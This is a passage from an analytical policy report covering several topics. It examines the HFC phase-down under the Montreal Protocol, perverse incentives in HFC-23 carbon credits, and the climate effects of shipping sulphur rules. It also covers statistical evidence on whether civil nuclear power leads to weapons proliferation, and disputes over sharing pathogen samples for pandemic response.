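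The result was the IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005). It compared substitutes and ways to stop leaks separately for refrigeration, air conditioning, foams, aerosols, fire protection and solvents. It reported that the combined emissions of CFCs and their main fluorinated replacements had fallen from about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year around 1990 to about 2.5 billion around 2000. It projected that HFCs would account for only about 1% of greenhouse forcing in 2015, with significant but very uncertain growth after that.

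The joint study also identified a gap between the two treaties. Old refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, along with chemical stockpiles, still held fluorinated gases equivalent to about 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol limited the production of CFCs but not their escape from existing equipment, and the climate treaties did not cover CFCs. Each regime's own reports could easily have missed this gap, because to people working within either regime it looked like the other's responsibility.

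The experts could only advise, however, and the rule on HFCs took another 11 years.

| Year | Step | Years since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland warn about CFCs and ozone | – |
| 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol lists HFCs as greenhouse gases | 10 |
| 1999 | Members of the Montreal Protocol first consider its joint benefits for ozone and climate | 2 |
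| 2002 | Both regimes request a joint report | 3 |
| 2005 | Joint report appears | 3 |
| 2009 | Negotiations on HFCs begin under the Montreal Protocol | 4 |
| 2016 | States adopt the Kigali Amendment | 7 |
| 2019 | First limits take effect, in developed countries | 3 |
| 2023 | World production and consumption of HFCs peak | 4 |

States had formally recognised HFCs as greenhouse gases in 1997, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Agreeing on a phase-down took until 19 years after that recognition, and output peaked after 26. Negotiation was the longest step. IGSD records a joint proposal by the United States, Mexico and Canada to phase down HFCs under the ozone treaty, but the treaty's members still had to settle who would cut first and who would pay.

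The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, the first group of chemicals it controlled that do not deplete ozone. The legal basis was the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which obliges members to protect health and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. There was also a practical reason to use the protocol, which regulates what factories make and what countries consume, whereas the climate treaties regulate emissions. The Ozone Secretariat argues that controlling production suited HFCs better because substitutes already existed for many uses.

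Under the amendment, developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% from their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and have until 2045 to make an 80% cut. A smaller group starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to make an 85% cut. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment.

### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

While the two regimes were studying HFCs, a climate programme created a second conflict. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, as waste. HCFC-22 was a replacement for CFCs that still damaged ozone, though less than they did, and the Montreal Protocol did not limit its use in developing countries until 2013. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could burn the HFC-23 and sell credits for the emissions this prevented.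 Companies in richer countries could use those credits to cover their own emissions.

The rules counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces 1% as much HFC-23 as waste, it earns 1.17 million credits for destroying that waste. If the operator runs the process less cleanly and the figure rises to 3%, the factory earns 3.51 million. The additional 2.34 million credits do not reduce emissions, because the extra gas would not have existed without the payment. But they allow their buyers to emit 2.34 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the programme raises total emissions.

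Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that capturing the waste gas would cost less than €100 million, while the credits would be worth €4.7 billion. Payments that large gave factories a reason to produce more of the waste gas and more of the refrigerant, HCFC-22, which the ozone treaty was trying to phase out.

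The programme's designers had foreseen some of this, so they admitted only existing plants and capped the waste that could earn credits at 3% of refrigerant output. Plant records suggest that the cap was too loose. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Lambert Schneider, 2011) found that some plants generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, 2015) found a starker pattern in a sister programme. Every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas, increased its waste to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. The timing makes an innocent explanation, such as ageing equipment, hard to believe.

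Officials corrected the incentive in stages. In 2011 the board of the Clean Development Mechanism reduced the creditable rate to 1%. From 2013 the European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits. The Kigali Amendment then replaced payment with a requirement that members destroy HFC-23 from their factories as far as practicable.

Ending the payments for destroying HFC-23 evidently did not ensure that factories would destroy the gas without them. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) estimates from air samples that emissions reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, more than in any earlier year, although China and India had reported measures that should have eliminated most of them. In November 2026 the protocol's members were still discussing the gap between reported and observed emissions. According to the Ozone Secretariat,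 they encouraged countries to share observations voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

### Cleaner ship fuel and East Asian air

Sulphur pollution involves a more direct trade-off. Burning fuel that contains sulphur produces particles that damage lungs and hearts. The same particles reflect sunlight, and they make clouds brighter by giving water vapour more surfaces to condense on, which produces more, smaller droplets. Removing the pollution saves lives, but it also removes a cooling effect that had offset some warming.

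On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* (Sofiev et al., 2018), published two years earlier, forecast that the rule would cut early deaths from ship pollution by 34%, to about 250,000 a year. That implies roughly 130,000 fewer deaths a year. The paper also forecast that the rule would remove about 80% of the cooling from ship particles.

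Later estimates of the lost cooling differ by a factor of eight.

| Estimate | Added forcing, W/m² | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues (2025) | 0.5 | Satellite measurements of absorbed sunlight in shipping regions |
| Yuan and colleagues (2024) | 0.2 over the oceans, or about 0.14 worldwide | Satellite cloud data combined with a model of particles |
| Gettelman and colleagues (2024) | 0.12 | Climate model simulations |
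| Skeie and colleagues (2024) | 0.06–0.09 | Several climate models |

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over different areas. Yuan and colleagues' *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock produces substantial radiative warming* gives an average over the oceans, which cover about 70% of the planet. Averaged over the whole globe, its figure is smaller and close to the one in Gettelman and colleagues' *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?* The remaining differences are mostly due to clouds, because models differ in how much a given change in particles brightens them. In Skeie and colleagues' *Multi-model effective radiative forcing of the 2020 sulfur cap for shipping*, the estimates vary even when the change in emissions is the same.

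The highest estimate, 0.5 W/m², comes from Hansen and colleagues' *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, which works backwards from an observed increase in absorbed sunlight to its cause and so doesn't rely on a model to simulate clouds. But clouds also change with natural variation and with warming itself, and the estimate will be too high if the method wrongly attributes any of those changes to shipping. The other three estimates are close to one another, which suggests that 0.5 W/m² is too high, though all three could be too low if models generally understate the effect of particles on clouds.

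Temperature estimates differ further because the oceans take years to respond. Yuan and colleagues used a simple calculation that assumed a fairly quick response and concluded that the rule could double the rate of warming in the 2020s. *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions are within internal variability* (Watson-Parris and colleagues, 2025) reports average warming of 0.03°C over 2020–2040, with a range from −0.09 to 0.19°C, based on 18 runs of a full climate model. In those runs the effect peaked around 2029, so it could explain little of the record heat of 2023. A few hundredths of a degree is the better-supported figure, and on that basis the health benefit looks much larger than the harm from the added warming.

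Cuts in East Asian air pollution, mostly in China, had a larger effect. Samset and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, used eight climate models to simulate a 75% fall in the region's sulphur emissions, and found that it warmed the world by 0.07°C, give or take 0.05°C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts current human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade, and attributes the high rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from particles. At that rate, the East Asian clean-up added about two and a half years' worth of warming.

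In both cases, the clean-up exposed warming caused by greenhouse gases. The particles wash out of the air within days or weeks, so they had masked this warming only while people kept polluting. Bringing the pollution back would also bring back the deaths it caused. Deliberately cooling the planet with particles high in the atmosphere is one proposed substitute, but it has its own dangers. The more obvious remedy is to cut greenhouse gases faster. The IMO could do some of this itself, since it regulates ships' carbon emissions as well as their sulphur. Its double role suggests that a trade-off between two problems can remain even when one agency handles both.

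### Why states could repair the HFC problem

Measurement helped a good deal because HFCs last long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. Scientists can therefore use a few remote stations to work out how much the world emits, whatever governments report, and this is how they found the HFC-23 emissions missing from official reports. It is much harder to measure what would have happened without the rules. Every figure for avoided warming, including the well-established ones, combines an observation with an assumed alternative, and for the distant future both are projections.

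The industry was also unusually easy to regulate. Only 19 factories took part in the HFC-23 projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, so officials could examine each factory's records. Substitutes arrived as rules tightened, so nobody had to give up air conditioning. In 2007 chemical companies announced new refrigerants for cars in response to a European limit, and by 2022 most new cars sold in the European Union, the United States and Japan used one of them.

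The experts overlapped as well. The five people who wrote the 2007 study of the protocol's climate benefits worked for a Dutch environmental agency, two American government agencies and the chemical company DuPont. Experts on the atmosphere and on the products could agree on the facts before diplomats argued about the cuts. DuPont's commercial interest in replacement chemicals is a reason for some caution about the advice, but here it favoured a change that also helped the climate.

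Finally, the members could amend a treaty that nearly every state had joined, and they had a fund to help poorer countries comply. In November 2026 they agreed on a budget of $695 million for that fund for 2027–2029. Countries would lack this starting point for a danger with no treaty, or with one that the most important states reject. Even with these advantages, members at the November 2026 meeting could not agree on how host countries would run the new monitoring stations under discussion for regions that have few, especially in the global South.

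## History and statistics: nuclear power as climate policy and the spread of nuclear weapons

No instrument measures how much a new nuclear power programme raises the chance of war, so researchers have to rely on the historical record of which countries built reactors, which sought weapons, and in what order. That record is short, beginning in 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. By one common count, 17 countries have sought nuclear weapons since then, and seven of them succeeded.

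### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons makers want about 90%. Most of the effort in reaching 90% comes early, because natural uranium has about 140 uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom, and by 4% enrichment only 24 are left to remove.

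Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. The shares below follow from the standard formula, if the plant's waste still holds 0.3% uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 content | Atoms of uranium-238 per atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 0% |
| 4% (ordinary reactor fuel) | 24 | 74% |
| 20% | 4 | 92% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 0.1 | 100% |

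Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 units of separative work. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a weapon, and producing that takes about 5,400 units. An enrichment plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 18 bombs a year, once its operators had rearranged the equipment.

The other route is plutonium, which forms in fuel as a reactor runs. A large power reactor makes roughly 200 kg a year, and the IAEA's threshold for a weapon is 8 kg. But the plutonium is in intensely radioactive spent fuel, and a country needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water suit bomb-makers best, though plutonium from the much more common light-water reactors can also work.

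A country that imports its nuclear fuel and leaves the spent fuel in storage has electricity but no bomb material. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant can produce that material, so it could decide to make weapons, though it may have no wish for them. Carlson (2022), writing about the Asia-Pacific, uses the usual term for this capability, *nuclear latency*.

Under safeguards, IAEA inspectors compare a country's records of nuclear material with what they find, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect missing material. They can raise an alarm but cannot stop a government from diverting material. Henry Sokolski, a longstanding critic of nuclear exports, argues that inspectors may raise the alarm too late when fuel-making plants are involved, because a state can hide such a plant or misuse a declared one before they notice.

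### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that states share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Western countries then helped Iran, India, Pakistan, Israel and others start reactor programmes, and often supplied highly enriched uranium as fuel.

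India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, relied on a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied under peaceful-use agreements (Hibbs 2021). The reactor, CIRUS, was a research reactor and generated no electricity. Indian engineers extracted its plutonium in a plant they had built between 1958 and 1964. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, records that they bought the processing equipment in the United States and Europe and had American training. This caused little alarm because most governments assumed that reprocessing was for civilian use.

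India had never joined the NPT. States that do join renounce nuclear weapons, and in return they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV. The article does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can lawfully acquire most of what it needs to build a bomb, as long as it admits inspectors.

Exporting countries closed part of this gap outside the treaty. In the 1970s they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions of sale (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). In 1978 the United States began to require its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

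### Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements from 1950–2000 in which one state offered another nuclear technology, material or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely both to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, increased the likelihood.

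Fuhrmann's dissertation shows the calculations behind an earlier version of the analysis. He followed each country year by year until it began a weapons programme, and used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance of starting at any given time. Each additional agreement raised that chance by 11%. Having an enduring rival raised it by 868%, and being industrially developed raised it by 325%. Argentina went from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978, the year it began its programme. Fuhrmann calculates that these eight extra agreements raised its chance by 88%, which he gets by adding 11% eight times. The effects multiply in a Cox model, so the increase should be about 130%.

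The 11% estimate depends heavily on which other variables the model includes. When Fuhrmann included agreements alone, each one raised the chance by less than 2%. That may be because the countries with the most agreements include rich and secure ones with little reason to build a bomb (Luxembourg had 63). A real effect could therefore stay hidden until the analyst adjusts for wealth and rivalry. But because the estimate grows sixfold with adjustment, its reliability depends on whether the adjustments are sound.

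Miller counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme only if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction. He found 28 such countries, including Japan, Sweden and Finland, that never sought weapons between 1945 and 2009. Ten countries sought weapons while they had an energy programme, but five of them started the weapons programme first. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began seeking weapons, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb at all.

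He then compared rates for 1954–2000, counting each country in each year as one observation. His percentages imply these numbers of new weapons programmes.

| Situation | Observations | Programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
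| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Counting reactors under construction changes the estimated risk from slightly lower to two and a half times as high. Three programmes account for the entire reversal. One of the four programmes in the third row is Iran's, which began during the war with Iraq, when Iran had suspended work on its reactor. Without Iran, the association is no longer close to statistical significance.

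Miller also ran nine regressions with different measures and controls. Seven showed a negative association between energy programmes and weapons programmes, but none of the nine results was statistically significant at the 95% level. In a model that adjusts for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher with an energy programme and more than seven times higher with industrial capacity. Miller acknowledges that the rarity of weapons programmes limits what the tests can detect. His data are good evidence against energy programmes having a large effect, but rather weak evidence against a modest one.

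### Why an energy programme might hold a country back

Miller accepts that reactors bring useful skills. He argues that they also bring two restraints, and that governments created both because they feared the spread of weapons.

A nuclear energy programme attracts foreign attention. Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of assessments where the country had an energy programme and in 52% where it did not. Their assessments of countries with energy programmes were not much more accurate overall, because they overestimated the weapons programme in 48% of them. Countries seeking weapons also faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had an energy programme, compared with 9% if they did not. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme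 in Iraq and judged that progress towards a weapon would depend on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq later acquired enrichment technology largely undetected.

An energy programme also gives suppliers something to withhold. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American pressure over their nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to comply, because it expected to get half its electricity from reactors and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on the United States for their defence, so Miller calls them easy cases for his argument.

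France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them in favour of other priorities. The restraint therefore depends on suppliers being willing to enforce it. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that it weakens as the American share of the nuclear market shrinks.

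### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counts as civil nuclear activity. By Miller's list, seven countries sought weapons without an energy programme. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) signed agreements related to nuclear power between 1945 and 2003 but did not start building a power reactor in that period. These five therefore had civil cooperation if agreements count, but not if only reactors do. The lists of weapons seekers also differ. Of these five countries, the lists in Fuhrmann's dissertation include only Iraq and Libya.

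Fuhrmann and Miller differ in the same way over India's 1974 test. It is Fuhrmann's clearest example, but the plutonium came from a research reactor, and Miller excludes research reactors from his analysis. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, a polemic against nuclear power, criticises him for this. Miller argues that many countries have run research reactors without later building power stations, and that the policy debate is about power stations. That is fair, but a country new to nuclear power usually needs trained staff and foreign cooperation too, so a government considering its first reactor can't ignore Fuhrmann's result.

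Selection is a harder problem. A government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to seek civil nuclear agreements, so the wish for weapons could explain the agreements. Fuhrmann's dissertation found that states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. He tried to separate the two effects by estimating them jointly, and his conclusion held, but that method needs a factor that influences weapons decisions only through its effect on agreements. Such factors are hard to find when the same rivalries and alliances shape both. Miller measured the start of weapons programmes a year after the reactor data, which helps only if governments don't plan more than a year ahead.

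Later work has not settled the matter. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined IAEA assistance since 1972 and found that countries receiving help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The IAEA, which inspects for diversion, may therefore have added to the danger through its other job of promoting nuclear technology. In 2024 Kaplow built statistical models from one period, tested them on others, and found that the factors behind weapons programmes had changed over time, so an average for 1950–2000 may be a poor guide to the 2030s. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling*, criticise earlier studies for confusing cause and effect and using overlapping variables, and propose a deep-learning tool for prediction. Better forecasts would help inspectors but would not show whether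 reactors cause weapons programmes.

Both sides of the dispute also consider only whether a country seeks a bomb. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) returns to his argument that the ability to build a bomb can itself give a country some deterrence. If he is right, a state could enrich uranium, stop short of a weapon and still alarm its neighbours, and this would not show up in either of the earlier studies.

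### What a tripling of nuclear power could do for the climate

At COP28, the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, more than 20 governments pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity from its 2020 level by 2050, and others have joined since. The pledge is voluntary and sets no national quotas. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, cites an IAEA forecast that capacity will reach 1,000 gigawatts by 2050, partly to supply data centres. That figure is the upper end of the agency's projections.

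About 380 gigawatts of nuclear capacity were in operation in the mid-2020s, so reaching 1,000 gigawatts means adding 620. By a rough calculation, those added reactors would generate about 4,600 terawatt-hours a year if they ran 85% of the time. If they replaced coal plants, they would avoid about 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 11% of recent emissions from fossil fuels. If they replaced gas, they would avoid about 1.8 billion tonnes. If they were built instead of wind and solar farms, they would avoid almost nothing.

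The IPCC's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. If nuclear capacity grows steadily to 2050 and output then stays constant, the new reactors would prevent about 0.02°C of warming by 2050 and 0.12°C by 2100 in the coal case, and less than half as much in the gas case. That is useful, though smaller than the upper estimates for the Kigali Amendment. These figures assume that the world adds 620 gigawatts by 2050, which would take about 26 gigawatts a year on top of replacing old reactors. In 2023 and 2024, the world connected fewer than 10 gigawatts a year.

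The added risk of proliferation can be estimated in a similar way, but the data are worse. Suppose that 20 countries build their first reactors and run them for 25 years. At Miller's base rate of 0.20% a year, one of the 20 would be expected to start a weapons programme even without reactors. If reactors raised the odds by 40%, they would add 0.4 of a programme. Four of the nine weapons seekers with energy programmes in Miller's data acquired a bomb, so this would mean about 0.2 of an additional nuclear-armed state. The unadjusted rate of 0.51% would give about 0.7, and Miller's negative estimates would mean fewer nuclear-armed states.

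Nobody has a reliable figure for how much one more nuclear-armed state raises the chance of nuclear war, so the calculation can't go further. But it does show that the climate benefit depends on how many gigawatts are built, while the weapons risk depends on how many new countries gain the relevant skills and plants. China, France and the United States could together add hundreds of gigawatts without creating a new nuclear-armed state.

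### The dispute over fuel for new reactors

Some of the planned growth would use small modular reactors, and several advanced designs need *high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. International rules treat anything below 20% as low-enriched and so as unsuitable for a weapon. But *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and colleagues, argued that a state or group could make a practical bomb from material near the top of the HALEU range without enriching it further, and that some reactors would hold enough for one. The paper proposed a limit of 10–12% for power-reactor fuel unless governments could show that higher levels were safe.

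The argument for keeping the 20% limit is that a bomb made from uranium below it would need hundreds of kilograms, which would make the bomb heavy and the theft hard to conceal. A lower limit would also force companies to redesign reactors or refuel them more often. Outsiders can't determine how well such a bomb would work, because governments keep the necessary calculations secret. But they can assess the risk of further enrichment without those calculations. A country with a stock of 20% uranium has already done 92% of the work towards weapons grade, and a small hidden plant could do the rest.

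### Options that might reduce both risks

If the danger lies mainly in enrichment and reprocessing, a multinational fuel supply could let countries run reactors without doing either. In a modest version of this, the IAEA has since 2019 held a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, for members whose supply fails for political reasons. Under a more ambitious proposal, an international association would lease and certify the sites where countries make fuel. Len Weiss objected that states would be giving up sovereignty, but *A Fuel Cycle Association Would Encourage and Reward Strong NPT Compliance* (2011) replies that they would accept only the ordinary obligations of a contract and of the NPT. This answers the legal objection better than the political one, since a government that wants its own plant for prestige or as a hedge will not want the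 contract. Sokolski adds that major dangers would remain even with fuel banks.

Miller's findings suggest another difficulty with fuel banks. Taiwan gave way because a supplier could cut off its fuel, and a bank that guaranteed delivery unconditionally would remove that pressure. The guarantee therefore has to lapse when a country breaks its safeguards obligations. Customers will then ask who decides whether a country has done so, and whether the decision will be fair.

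States could also agree to limit enrichment directly. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or attached stricter safeguards, case by case. Small energy programmes rarely have an economic reason to enrich their own fuel, so limits would do little harm to the climate. But countries without enrichment plants regard a ban as a breach of the NPT's Article IV bargain, and RSIS reports that more of them now want enrichment to secure their fuel supply. In May 2026 the NPT's members failed to agree even on a closing document, largely because of a sentence about Iran, so they are unlikely to write new limits soon.

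Nuclear suppliers compete with one another, and the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe regards this competition as the main factor in when nuclear weapons spread. A strict seller may lose the customer to a laxer one, so New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* defends American nuclear exports as good for non-proliferation. This argument serves exporters' interests, and it holds only while American conditions remain stricter than those of rivals. A limit on enrichment would work better if the main suppliers adopted it together.

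Governments could instead choose other low-carbon power. Wind turbines and solar panels don't give a country skills for making nuclear weapons, and where they can replace coal at a similar cost, they come closest to a risk-superior option. But their output varies, so a grid that relies on them needs storage, long transmission lines or backup plants, and some countries have poor sites for all of these. How much nuclear power is worth its risks therefore depends on the country and on what would otherwise supply its electricity.

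Avoiding nuclear power would not stop a determined state from building nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea built theirs without a nuclear energy programme, and Miller cites work by Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills can build centrifuges in secret. If such a country had no power reactors, suppliers could not put pressure on it by withholding fuel.

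## Case studies: pandemics, biological weapons and deterrence

Researchers can count reactors and weapons programmes, but nobody has a comparable count of delayed virus samples, biological laboratories whose purpose was misread, or attacks that a nuclear threat prevented. The evidence on these subjects therefore consists of treaty texts, official statements and a few well-recorded episodes. It can show what a rule requires and how a particular harm has happened, but not how common that harm is, partly because people write about a delayed sample and not about the hundreds that arrive on time.

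### Control over virus samples

When a new virus appears, laboratories elsewhere need samples quickly to develop tests, choose vaccine strains and check whether existing drugs work. The Nagoya Protocol can delay their access. States adopted it in 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, mainly because companies had turned plants and microbes from poorer countries into profitable products and given those countries little in return. A member may require anyone who wants genetic material from its territory to get its consent first and agree on how to share the benefits. Some national laws apply these requirements to viruses as well as to medicinal plants.

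The protocol had 131 members by July 2021. A legal analysis in ASIL Insights (2021) describes a patchwork of inconsistent national rules, and reports that many people consider one-to-one deals incompatible with the fast international exchange that pandemic control needs. Obtaining consent and agreeing on terms can take several weeks or months, according to an explainer from GHTC, a coalition that lobbies for global health research. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows about eighteenfold in three weeks. Waiting three weeks for a sample rarely delays the response by that long, though, because laboratories can do a lot with a published genetic sequence. In January 2020, vaccine designers started work from the sequence of the COVID-19 virus that Chinese scientists had posted.

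The best-documented delays concern seasonal influenza. The WHO recommends vaccine strains each February and September, and manufacturers then need about six months to make the doses, so a virus sample that arrives a few weeks late can miss that season's vaccine. GISAID's *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol* (2019) refers to several such delays in late 2018 alone. GISAID has a stake in the matter because it runs a large database of virus sequences under its own access rules, but the WHO also expressed concern about such delays. None of these accounts estimates how many infections resulted, and the harm from a poorly matched seasonal vaccine is far smaller than a global catastrophe.

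*The public health implications of implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2021), by health activists in the People's Health Movement, makes a related objection. It argues that others have misrepresented the delays as a problem for pandemic influenza, when nobody has identified any delays there. That may be true, but the rules have hardly been tested, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009 and the protocol took effect in 2014. The viruses that laboratories have exchanged since then as possible pandemic threats came from sporadic cases, such as people who caught bird flu from poultry.

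Pandemic influenza has its own arrangement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which states adopted in 2011 to settle a dispute over virus samples. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples to the WHO's laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it did not expect to be able to afford the vaccine. Under the framework, national laboratories send potentially pandemic viruses to a WHO network. Companies that use the network help to pay for it, and those that receive the viruses sign contracts promising benefits such as vaccine doses or manufacturing licences.

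The delays occurred with seasonal influenza, which the framework excludes. This is some evidence that a prior bargain removes the conflict, but it compares only two categories of one disease. Indonesia also refused to share samples three years before states adopted the Nagoya Protocol, so a government that feels cheated can withhold them without it. Countries might still not exchange samples freely if there were no access rules, and assuming that they would overstates how much risk the rules add.

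The WHO secretariat's study, *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol and Pathogen Sharing* (2016), concluded that the protocol affects the response to infectious disease but also offers opportunities to advance both public health and fair sharing. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that governments and other respondents thought the protocol could build trust and so encourage more countries to share pathogens. GISAID complains that a follow-up report in 2019 repeated the opportunities and ignored the delays. The complaint is reasonable, because respondents' hope that trust will grow does not show how fast samples travel. However, the Indonesian episode adds to the survey's support for the argument about trust.

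### The case for access rules, and the missing annex

Detecting an outbreak helps other countries but can harm the country that reports it. When scientists in Botswana and South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa. By the end of that year, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Companies had relied on viral data from around the world but sold most of the early doses to governments that could pay well. Poorer countries have little leverage over such sales except control of their virus samples, which they lose once they share them.

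Fair access also helps control disease. Where people lack vaccines, a virus keeps spreading and has more chances to mutate, and a health ministry that expects only a travel ban in return has less reason to report an outbreak promptly. A rule that gives countries vaccine doses in exchange for virus samples could therefore lower pandemic risk as well as correct an injustice, provided the exchange doesn't delay the samples.

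States are trying to write such a rule in the 2025 Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their output of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that share donated. The annex has to specify who shares which pathogens and data, and what contracts companies sign in return.

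*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 talks Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing". Indonesia, speaking for a cross-regional group, added that no country wanted to "depend on charity" in the next pandemic. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that developing countries had already united in September behind binding contracts with drug makers; voluntary promises would leave them where they were in 2021.

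The Africa Group proposes a "federated model", in which pathogen samples and data stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would accept an access agreement with the relevant country or regional centre and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. One objection is that companies can get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan replied on behalf of its region that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. The model could bring back the delays seen under the Nagoya Protocol if companies had to negotiate with each centre during an outbreak. Standard agreements, signed in advance, would avoid most of those delays.

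The Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was still unfinished in December 2026. Negotiators began work in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. They spent a week in September on definitions, laboratories and databases without reaching consensus, though Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegations saw views converging. The draft at that point included a note about possibly excluding influenza viruses from the definition of pathogens with pandemic potential. On 13 November members reaffirmed that they aim to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can sign the agreement only after the annex is adopted (PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas), so the agreement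 is not yet binding on any country, 19 months after its adoption.

### Defensive research that resembles weapons work

A laboratory that tests an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, and its staff may want to make the fine powder an attacker would use so they can estimate what an attack would do. A weapons programme also does both, so the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, distinguishes defensive research from weapons work by purpose. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as well as weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

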